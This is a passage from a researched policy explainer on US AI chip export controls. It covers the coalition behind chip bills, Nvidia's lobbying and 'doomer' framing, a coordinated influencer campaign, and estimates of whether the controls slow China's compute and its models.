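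Advocates have also turned the China argument against opponents of safety rules. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes his argument that export policy could raise that advantage to 30 times or cut it to 1.7 times, while safety rules would barely raise the cost of training. Someone who opposes safety rules because of China but supports selling it chips is therefore worried about the wrong policy. Advocates can make this point more convincingly because they have campaigned for chip controls themselves.

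### Where the partners part ways

The alliance on chips does not extend to every AI issue. The clearest example is *preemption*, the use of federal law to override state laws. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the federal budget bill. Nearly all of them voted for it, including Bill Huizenga and Brian Mast, who sponsored two of the chip bills. Some may not have noticed the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member from Georgia, said she had not known about it and would have voted no if she had.

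Safety groups including Encode opposed the ban because the states had been passing AI laws while Congress had not. They found allies in Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley and 17 Republican governors. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban, negotiated a five-year version with Blackburn, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others complained to her office. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

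The idea returned within months. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Republicans were openly divided over it by November 2025. Supporters hoped to put it in the defense bill, where ARI wanted to put the GAIN AI Act. The final bill included neither measure.

The populists have also asked for more on safety than the chip letters did. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes an open letter, led by Humans First, asking Trump to require safety tests before companies release their most advanced models. Bannon signed it with Steinhauser and an official of the Future of Life Institute. The letter's request is much closer to what the safety case for chip controls requires, because mandatory tests would make American companies use some of their lead for safety.

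But the populists are difficult partners on immigration. Humans First wants visa restrictions along with chip controls, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants immigration rules that help the United States keep highly skilled workers. Many AI engineers and safety researchers in America came from abroad.

Working on chips has at least given advocates a chance to raise these other issues. In February 2026 Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, including Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had cast the only vote to keep the ban on state AI laws. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026), Tillis left the meeting agreeing with Amodei that Congress should not override state laws without replacing them.

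## How have Nvidia and its allies fought the campaigns?

Nvidia spent about $90,000 on federal lobbying in 2022 and almost $5 million in 2025. It also worked through the chip industry's trade association, appealed directly to President Trump, and told Republicans that people who feared an AI apocalypse were behind the chip bills. White House support helped it defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Calling its opponents "doomers" seems to have persuaded few members of Congress. By late 2026, Nvidia's closeness to senior officials had become a liability.

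### What Nvidia has spent

Before 2023, Nvidia said little in public about policy and usually let trade associations speak for it, according to *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025). In early 2024, it was still paying only two outside firms, each $80,000 per quarter, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* reports. Its spending jumped in 2025, after the Diffusion Rule threatened to limit its sales in most of the world.

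| Period | Nvidia's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $90,000 |
| 2023 | $500,000 |
| 2024 | About $640,000, if the first quarter was typical |
| 2025 | $4.97 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million |

Goldman took the first two figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. The 2025 total comes from the Revolving Door Project, a group that studies corporate influence on government. The 2026 figures come from a disclosure by NVIDIA (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

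Nvidia's lobbying was busiest from July to September 2025, when the Senate was considering the GAIN AI Act. According to Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, the company spent $1.9 million in those three months. It spent another $1.46 million in the last quarter of the year, while negotiators were settling the defense bill, according to Quiver Quantitative.

Senator Jim Banks has accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat the GAIN AI Act. That is almost exactly what the company reported for all its federal lobbying in 2025, so it probably spent much less on that one bill. Companies do not have to break down their lobbying spending by subject. Nvidia's disclosure for early 2026 lists the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, but also covers energy, quantum computing and competition policy.

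The totals also leave out advertising and most public relations, which the law does not count as lobbying. Even $5 million is very little compared with the sales at stake. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia earned that much from licensed chips for China in less than five hours, on average.

Much of the money pays for people who know Congress well. Nvidia had four lobbyists in 2022 and 34 later, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), which summarizes reporting by CBS News. One of its own lobbyists was legislative director for Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee when it accused BIS of being too lenient. Others worked for Democrats. According to Legis1, the law firm Brownstein Hyatt added ten more, including a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader and, apparently, another former chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee.

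Nvidia also formed a political action committee in August 2026, according to *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying* (Lee, 2026). Such a committee collects voluntary donations from employees and gives them to candidates, to whom the company may not donate its own money.

### Tim Teter and the trade association

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 1, 2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a lobbying effort worth nearly $10.5 million. Part of the effort went through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where Teter is a longtime board member.

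The association itself reported spending far less, $1.82 million in 2025, which was the most in its history. Together, it and Nvidia, which reported $4.97 million, spent about $6.8 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find the other $3.7 million in the filings. Some of it may date from 2026, when Nvidia reported another $2.5 million in the first half of the year. Until someone accounts for the rest, $6.8 million is the safer figure for 2025, though it includes some spending unrelated to China.

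The association is useful to Nvidia mainly because it speaks for the whole chip industry. When it called location checks "potentially infeasible," members of Congress could take that as the judgment of many companies, even though Nvidia was building its own tracking tool. A former official of the association told CBS News that Teter had co-opted it to fight stricter controls. Another former industry official called Teter an "aggressive attack dog," according to Turner.

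These descriptions come from unnamed people who may have lost arguments with Teter. The association might well have opposed the controls without him, since other members also sell chips to China. AMD, for instance, lobbied on the Chip Security Act in 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

Teter helped lead the effort to loosen the export rules while also being responsible for Nvidia's compliance with them, which made his lobbying awkward. Jensen Huang told House investigators that "the buck stops" with Teter on export compliance, according to the committee's chairman, Brian Mast (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). As general counsel, Teter is also one of the people who must approve any lobbying of governments on Nvidia's behalf, under the company's policy on political activity. Many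 companies give their top lawyer both jobs. During an investigation into smuggling, House members questioned Teter in private on December 2, and the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness.

### Going straight to the president

Nvidia began courting Trump before he took office. A week before the inauguration in January 2025, its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, attacked the Diffusion Rule as a "regulatory morass" and praised the first Trump administration for laying the foundation of America's success in AI. Goldman called the statement "unusually blunt" for a company that had avoided taking sides in the election.

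Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then helped Huang reach the president. *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia's CEO a Direct Line to Trump* (Moore, 2026) quotes Lutnick as having promised Huang "really easy access to the president, because he's a national treasure." Lutnick and Teter also talked several times a day, according to three people who spoke to CBS News.

This access was most valuable during the fight over the GAIN AI Act. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that the White House lobbied against the bill. Huang met Trump and a group of Republican senators on December 3, 2025, the day Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the bill's defeat. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* reports that some senators found the meeting productive, but others,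 including John Kennedy of Louisiana, still doubted that selling advanced chips to China was safe. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

When Mast proposed that Congress review such sales, Huang replied that Commerce was the right place for export controls. "One source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty," he said. A reasonable argument for this is that BIS has technical specialists and can act faster than Congress, but Commerce was also the department where Nvidia had its best connections.

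Reporting in November 2026 made that look worse. Three times that year, Trump had approved action against the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips and Lutnick had held it up, according to Axios articles that Moore cites. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, but that Commerce "has the pen." Nobody has shown that Lutnick delayed to help Nvidia, but the episode gave Congress a good reason not to leave chip sales entirely to his department.

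Opponents of the bills also argued about procedure. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged Congress in the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to protect American technology without harming the chip industry. A "clean" defense bill has no unrelated additions, and members can support one without having to defend chip sales to China.

### Calling opponents "doomers"

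During the 2025 fight over the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, presented Republican chip bills as the work of effective altruists and "doomers," Silicon Valley slang for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Nvidia said the act would revive the Diffusion Rule, which it dismissed as doomer science fiction. At the time, the company stood to sell up to $50 billion of AI chips to China over the following year.

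The label was clearly meant to tie the bill to Democrats so that Republicans would drop it, even though one of their own senators had written it. Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor to effective altruist causes, has also given heavily to Democrats, and several people from the research center he funded had worked for Biden.

The description was partly accurate. Moskovitz's foundation had paid for much of the early research on chip controls, and safety groups were among the bill's active supporters. Anthropic reported lobbying on the GAIN AI Act in the third quarter of 2025, its first quarter with more than $1 million in lobbying spending, according to Axios.

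The label was a misleading description of the bill. The bill's supporters also included conservatives and large buyers of chips. Someone who really expected AI to destroy humanity would have had reason to oppose the bill, because it was meant to help American labs build powerful AI sooner.

The label also distracted from better arguments against the bill, such as Nvidia's statement that it could still fill new orders for some of its chips.

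The campaigners had made themselves somewhat vulnerable to the attack by leaving catastrophic risk out of their letters to Congress. Nvidia could then present views that the groups published elsewhere as a hidden agenda.

*Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* reported in 2025 that Republicans who supported the bill were shocked to hear it described as left-wing paranoia. Many people in Washington had never heard of the quarrel between doomers and their opponents and were puzzled by it. Banks said that he did not know "how anybody could be against this." The Senate still passed his measure, which failed only in the closed negotiations afterward, where the White House's opposition probably mattered much more than the label.

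### The influencer posts of January 2026

On January 15, 2026, the day the H200 rule took effect, a group of conservative accounts on X began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill had received little attention since Mast introduced it in December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to vote on it within a week.

ModelRepublic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* examined posts from 12 of these accounts, which had about nine million followers in total, without adjusting for overlap. The Midas Project, the nonprofit that publishes ModelRepublic, monitors AI companies and often criticizes them. It said it took no position on the bill.

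Many of the posts used the same language:

- Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the AI race.
- Seven said the bill would "strip" Trump of power.
- Four cited his authority as commander in chief.
- Three warned about Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House.
- Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners."
- Two made the same unusual typing error, writing "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I.

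Some of these similarities are weak evidence of shared talking points, because conservatives often talk about winning the AI race and people who dislike a bill often repeat one another. The typing error is much better evidence, because it is hard to make by accident and easy to copy. One of the two accounts posted it about three hours after the other and could have copied it. But the later post also shared the "Deep State partners" phrase with a third account. A common set of talking points would explain that more easily than someone borrowing from two different posts.

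Several of the posts also got basic facts wrong. They called the bill a Democratic project, and one said "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored it, but all of its sponsors at the time were Republicans. Laura Loomer wrote that Jeffries could use it to "greenlight" sales to China, but the bill would give Congress a way to block sales. The complaint that it would limit the president's power was fairer, although Congress has had similar powers over arms sales since 1976.

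ModelRepublic then looked for signs that someone had paid for the posts and found that several of the accounts had promoted films or causes linked to Influenceable, a public relations company that recruits conservative influencers. In 2025 a journalist reported that Influenceable had offered people $1,000 or more per post to criticize a plan to stop food aid recipients from buying soda with their benefits. Two of the accounts had labeled earlier posts about a film as paid partnerships.

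ModelRepublic acknowledged that none of this shows anyone paid for the posts about the chip bill. It did not know whether Influenceable was involved, and it accepted that like-minded people might have shared talking points without being paid. Its only evidence against Nvidia was that the company would benefit. Loomer has strongly denied taking money for her posts. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts that ModelRepublic managed to contact did not answer its questions, which it sent on a Friday night, leaving them very little time to reply.

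Sacks gave the posts some official support by sharing one that blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff for the bill, with the comment "Correct."

The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), a conservative news service, covered the story and added Mast's response. Mast told Huang on X that "you and your paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies, and accused the influencers of copying Nvidia's talking points, down to the spelling mistake. Mast offered no proof of payment, and the news service said there was no direct evidence of any. Nvidia did not answer its questions either.

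Only two committee members voted against the bill, so if the posts were meant to frighten the committee's Republicans, they failed. The posts may even have helped Mast by letting him present the opposition as a corporate campaign.

### Fear among researchers

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "widespread fear" among think-tank researchers and policy experts whose work goes against Nvidia's interests. He said they had heard rumors that the company had tried to get people fired and had encouraged hostile articles about them. *Steven Adler reports that NVIDIA is attempting to stifle pro-export-control speach* reproduces his account.

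Adler also heard that major AI companies disagreed with Nvidia about export controls but kept quiet because speaking out could hurt their businesses. That fear makes sense when chips are scarce, because a developer that gets its chips a few months late may fall behind its competitors and would struggle to prove that Nvidia had delayed them on purpose.

The post's title goes further than Adler's findings. Adler found "no smoking gun of wrongdoing," only a pattern of fear that affected the debate whether or not it was justified. Researchers can be afraid of a company that has done nothing to them, and those with a complaint were probably the most willing to talk. To show retaliation, Adler would have needed firmer evidence, such as a message from Nvidia to a researcher's employer or a delivery the company delayed after public criticism.

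Some companies have spoken out despite the fear. Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Anthropic has campaigned for chip controls for years. But both are large enough to be important to Nvidia, which gives them much more protection than a researcher at a small think tank with corporate donors. Nobody can count how many articles such researchers have decided not to write.

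### Which side has more money?

Nvidia does not clearly outspend the companies that have supported chip controls. The Next Web's figures for April to June 2026 cover lobbying on every subject:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Position on chip bills |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $4.36 million | Backed the GAIN AI Act in 2025; its trade association opposes the 2026 bills |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Backed the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act; its trade association opposes the 2026 bills |
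| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Supports all three 2026 bills |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Opposed the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act |

In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia spent nearly twice as much on lobbying as Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and Nvidia $2.54 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic also gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, about eight times what Nvidia reported for lobbying in 2025, though the group also works on other AI issues and buys election advertising.

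The safety movement fares worse in the comparison if Anthropic is left out. The nonprofits have no product that foreign governments want and no factories to promise a senator's state. Their leaders do not get calls from the president, as Huang did twice while he was out of his job in November. Nvidia could make its case as the most valuable company in the world, and it argued, among other things, that its sales kept China dependent on American technology.

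Amazon and Microsoft had far more lobbying money than Nvidia in 2025, but they lost the fight over the GAIN AI Act because the White House sided with Nvidia. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO for *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." That is an exaggeration for AI regulation in general, since Anthropic pays for campaigns in favor of stricter rules, and it is even less accurate for chips.

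Election spending is much larger than any of these lobbying budgets. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors, who included Anthropic, OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI. Most of the money was meant to influence AI regulation in general, so the total is a poor measure of support for chip controls.

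## Do the controls slow China's AI?

Chinese companies have far fewer advanced chips than American ones, in large part because of US export controls. Yet on most measures the best Chinese models are only about three to seven months behind the best American ones. The controls have probably made AI more expensive to develop in China and harder to offer to large numbers of users. Their effect on the quality of China's best models is much less certain, because Beijing has also limited purchases of American chips and nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done without the controls.

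### How much computing power each country gets

Researchers can compare the chips each country already has or the chips it adds each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, compared existing chips using public records of about 500 large clusters. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the data and China had 15%. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, so the real ratio could be quite different.

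The gap in new chips looks much wider. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants to minimize sales of powerful chips to China, published forecasts for 2026 in October 2025. The Trump administration was then considering whether Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. IFP converted every type of chip into the number of B300s with the same processing performance, and assumed the following:

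- American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, including 4.34 million from Nvidia.
- Chinese companies would produce the equivalent of 167,000.
- American buyers would get three quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and other countries would get the rest.

With no sales to China and no smuggling, American buyers would get 5.17 million, or 31 times as many as China.

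One of IFP's scenarios supposes that China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Nvidia makes extra chips to replace them, so American buyers lose nothing:

*China's new chips* = 0.26 × 4.34 million + 0.167 million ≈ 1.3 million

*American buyers' new chips* = 0.75 × 6.89 million ≈ 5.17 million

*US lead* = 5.17 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 4

If Nvidia's suppliers could not make the extra chips, American buyers would get fewer and the lead would fall to 3.3.

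| Sales to China in 2026 | US lead if chipmakers can raise output | US lead if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| None, but smugglers take 4% of American chips | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| Large sales by all American chip companies | 1.6 times | None; China gets 1.1 times as much |

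Scott Alexander's figures of 10, 30 and 1.7 times closely match these scenarios. The smuggling assumption has a very large effect and may be too high. Four percent of American output would match the processing performance of about a million H100s, while an estimated 450,000 chips of all kinds were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined.

IFP repeated this analysis for the H200 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published just before Trump approved the chip's sale to China. It estimated the US lead at 21 to 49 times with no sales, and roughly 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited sales. The ranges are wide partly because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H200 cannot, and IFP did not know how much developers would use them. It also estimated that a Chinese developer with enough H200s could match an American training cluster at about 50% extra cost, so the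 number of chips matters as much as how advanced each one is.

### What Nvidia sold in 2026

Actual sales were far below IFP's scenarios for legal exports. In May 2026 BIS's records still listed the roughly 879,000 chips it had licensed for China as "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that H200 exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

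Nvidia reported that it sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in the quarter ending in October, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue. In the scenario above, China would have supplied 22% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips.

If an H200 cost about $27,000, Nvidia sold roughly 90,000 of them, equal in processing performance to about 24,000 B300s. Adding these to IFP's forecast of Chinese production gives a US lead of about 27 times without smuggling, or 11 times with smuggling at IFP's rate. Legal sales therefore changed the US lead in new chips very little in 2026.

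Roughly 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, but that number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. Server makers may have bought some earlier, or the count may be too high. If all 600,000 entered service in China, the lead would fall to about 16 times, again not counting smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run them.

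These results depend on IFP's production forecasts, and the forecast for American chips has held up well so far. Nvidia's data center revenue in the latest quarter was 2.1 times its level a year earlier, while IFP had assumed that Nvidia's output would grow by a factor of 1.9 over the year. The forecast for Chinese production is much harder to check. The calculation also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it understates how much computing power they can use.

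### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the lag between them is a reasonable guide to the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using a combined index of test scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag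 had grown to 93 days because Kimi's score had not changed. A newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, then led with 368.

Other researchers have found longer lags, especially in cybersecurity:

| Source | Ability measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined test scores | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Combined test scores, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
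| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of tasks a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests, public and private | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

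The difference between public and private tests is a reason to treat the shortest lags with caution. Developers can prepare for a public test, even unintentionally, because its questions may end up in their training data. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. American developers have stronger unreleased models, though Chinese developers may have some too.

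The longer lag in cybersecurity is more relevant to the military case for controls than a lag in general test scores. But AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that this lag was between six and ten months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. Raschka's figures do not show a growing gap either. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, about twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release.

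Access to chips also does not guarantee a good model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when Amazon released it on December 1, although export controls do not limit Amazon's chip supply. Amazon may have cared more about low running costs than top scores, so the comparison with Kimi is only suggestive.

### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips

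A large ratio in compute corresponds to a fairly short delay when AI is improving quickly. Suppose a Chinese developer always has one eleventh of an American rival's compute, roughly the national ratio in IFP's smuggling scenarios. Amodei estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about fourfold a year. If both developers also double the compute in their largest training runs each year, each can do the equivalent of eight times as much training every year. The Chinese developer would then match today's American model after *t* years, where

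8^*t* = 11, so *t* ≈ 1.15 years, or about 14 months.

By the same calculation, a four-month lag corresponds to having half as much compute, since 8^(1/3) = 2. The growth rates are rough guesses, but the actual lag is so far below 14 months that something else must be helping Chinese developers.

One likely explanation is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much goes into its best model. Several leading companies share America's chips, which also serve hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A Chinese developer can put a larger share of its chips into one model. Even in IFP's smuggling scenarios, China would gain the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in 2026, enough for many clusters of tens of thousands each.

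A developer a few months behind the leaders also needs to spend less than they do, because it can read published research, avoid approaches that have already failed, and train on the answers of American models, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing. Chinese developers can add rented and smuggled chips to those they buy legally.

Test scores may also make the models look more alike than they are. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, thinks closed models are usually more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores. But according to 4o4-ai, Lambert still finds it "surprising" that closed models' advantage did not grow, given the difference in compute. That does not fit the expectation that the controls would push Chinese models steadily further behind.

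The shortage may matter more after a model is finished. A company with few chips can serve fewer customers, and its researchers wait longer to run experiments. The Carnegie Endowment argues that this effect compounds, because more chips make better products, which bring in money for more research. Lambert likewise calls the long-term contest "more of an economics question rather than an ability one" in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. If so, the controls could seriously damage Chinese companies' revenue years before the gap in test scores widened.

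Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

### How good are China's own chips, and how many can it make?

IFP collected forecasts that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1% to 2% of expected American output. Among the forecasters, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half from 2025, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by about two thirds.

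An AI chip needs a processor and high-bandwidth memory, and China has trouble making both. IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processors in 2025. China also had to discard far more of what it made, since only 5% to 20% of Huawei's processors worked, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. Memory was an even tighter limit. China's expected production for 2026 would be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, equal to about 55,000 Nvidia B300s.

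Huawei has partly avoided these limits by using stockpiled parts. When analysts took its AI chips apart, they always found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, which Huawei had obtained before the US tightened its rules. As of October 2025, IFP thought it possible that China had not yet mass-produced a complete Huawei AI chip.

Huawei's chips are also less capable than Nvidia's. Nvidia's H200 has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, and Huawei does not plan to match the H200 until late 2027. Huawei partly compensates by selling a system that links 384 of its chips, but the system does much less work per unit of electricity than Nvidia's best servers. Huawei's software also fails more often. Beijing had pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, but DeepSeek could not complete a training run on them.

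China's chip output depends heavily on foreign machines. Most of its companies can still buy some ASML lithography machines that can make 7-nanometer processors, such as the NXT:1980. IFP cites an analyst who doubts that Chinese manufacturers will offer a serious alternative within ten years. ASML sold its first machine of this type in 2003, long before it had one good enough for 7-nanometer chips. Equipment controls such as those in the MATCH Act may therefore limit Huawei more than any rule on Nvidia's sales would.

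Beijing has pushed companies toward domestic chips. In 2025, it banned imports of two weaker Nvidia models, the H20 and the RTX 6000D. According to Castro's *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026), the government reportedly ordered state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips that November, and officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. The government loosened its restrictions that August, when the first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

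James reported that month that Chinese chips had cornered the domestic market. That is easier when Nvidia, the main competitor, cannot deliver, and because chips are scarce in China, a large market share may still amount to few chips. Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than their government allowed, so many kept seeking access to them in data centers abroad.

### Would more sales keep China dependent on Nvidia?

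Opponents think the controls help Huawei. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that Beijing wants its own companies to capture the Chinese market and that Congress could bring this about. Castro prefers enforcement against particular offenders to broad new limits.

The dependence argument rests partly on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programmers use. Rewriting programs for another chip takes time, so Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia have less reason to switch to Huawei. If they do switch, their engineers help Huawei find and fix faults in its software.

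Just Security, a national security law journal, replies that this hold over Chinese developers will not last. Huawei is working on ways to run CUDA programs on other chips, and software that works on any company's chips would make switching easier. IFP accepts that a complete ban might lead DeepSeek to improve Huawei's software, but says Beijing has already pushed DeepSeek to do so. Better software would also be of limited use if Huawei could not make enough chips.

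IFP's main reply is that Nvidia's chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. Chinese demand exceeds what Huawei can produce, so Huawei would still sell everything it made, and Beijing would keep supporting it with subsidies and purchasing rules.

Events in 2026 partly tested both arguments. Washington licensed hundreds of thousands of chips, but Beijing accepted very few and kept promoting domestic ones. This counts strongly against the idea that offering China American chips would make it give up its own. But IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers, since China had no equivalent and had not yet restricted them. It underestimated how much computing power Beijing would sacrifice to support Chinese chipmakers.

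The industry could answer that Beijing distrusts American suppliers because of the earlier controls. That is probably part of the reason, and China's response to the ban on Intel processors for its supercomputers is a precedent. But Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry before October 2022, so the controls cannot be the whole explanation.

### Do export controls reduce research at home and increase it in China?

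Nvidia and other chip designers spend far more to develop a chip than to make each additional copy. Americans for Prosperity's *GAIN or Lose act?* argues that lost foreign sales therefore leave less money for research. The free-market group cites a finding by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that American companies' shares fell by an average of 2.5% when export restrictions hit their Chinese customers. The affected companies lost about $130 billion in market value.

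The general argument is sound, but it fits Nvidia poorly in 2026. The company's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, only about 2% of it from licensed sales to China. In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses, which include research. More sales to China would have increased its profits, but a lack of money was not limiting its research. The argument could be stronger for smaller suppliers, or for Nvidia if demand for AI chips collapsed.

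Americans for Prosperity also says export controls can encourage innovation in the countries they target. It reports that patenting rose by 65.1% in technologies related to the restrictions and by 41.6% in unrelated fields. It attributes these figures only to "research estimates," without naming the study, the companies or the years.

The increase is believable, because companies under restrictions have good reason to do more research. But even if the numbers are right, they don't show that China makes more or better AI chips because of the controls. A company can patent an idea it cannot manufacture, and subsidies may encourage companies to file more patents. The research matters for the AI race mainly if it replaces the foreign processors, memory and machines that Huawei lacks, and on IFP's figures it had not come close to doing so by late 2025.

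AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which Nvidia could sell China chips no better than those Chinese companies already mass-produce, and Washington would limit the number. Nvidia would compete with Huawei for customers, but Chinese developers would not automatically benefit from each improvement in American chips. The H200 would not qualify until Huawei could mass-produce a chip as good.

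### What would China have done without the controls?

The American lead in AI does not by itself prove that the controls work, though supporters often treat it as proof. Freifeld, in *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead*, quotes McGuire's explanation that the US has a big advantage in AI "because we have big advantages in computing power and in chips." McGuire may be right. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have closed their lag of a few months or moved ahead. But they might also have stayed a few months behind, because American companies started earlier and had more money.

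Comparing China's AI progress before and after the controls began in October 2022 does not show whether they slowed it. ChatGPT appeared the following month, and American and Chinese companies began spending far more on AI. The controls were also loose at first, since Chinese companies could buy the H800 until November 2023.

IFP found that developers typically keep training leading models on a generation of chips for about four years, so an H800 from 2023 could remain in use until 2027. Chinese models released so far are therefore fairly weak evidence of what happens when a country has to rely on chips it obtained under the stricter rules.

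The effect on compute is easier to see. Without any restrictions, China would very probably have bought many more chips than it got. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists applications to send China 3.4 million chips. That suggests strong demand, although some buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected Washington to cut their requests. Beijing's policy makes it impossible to say how much of the shortfall US controls caused.

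## Do these campaigns make an AI arms race more likely?

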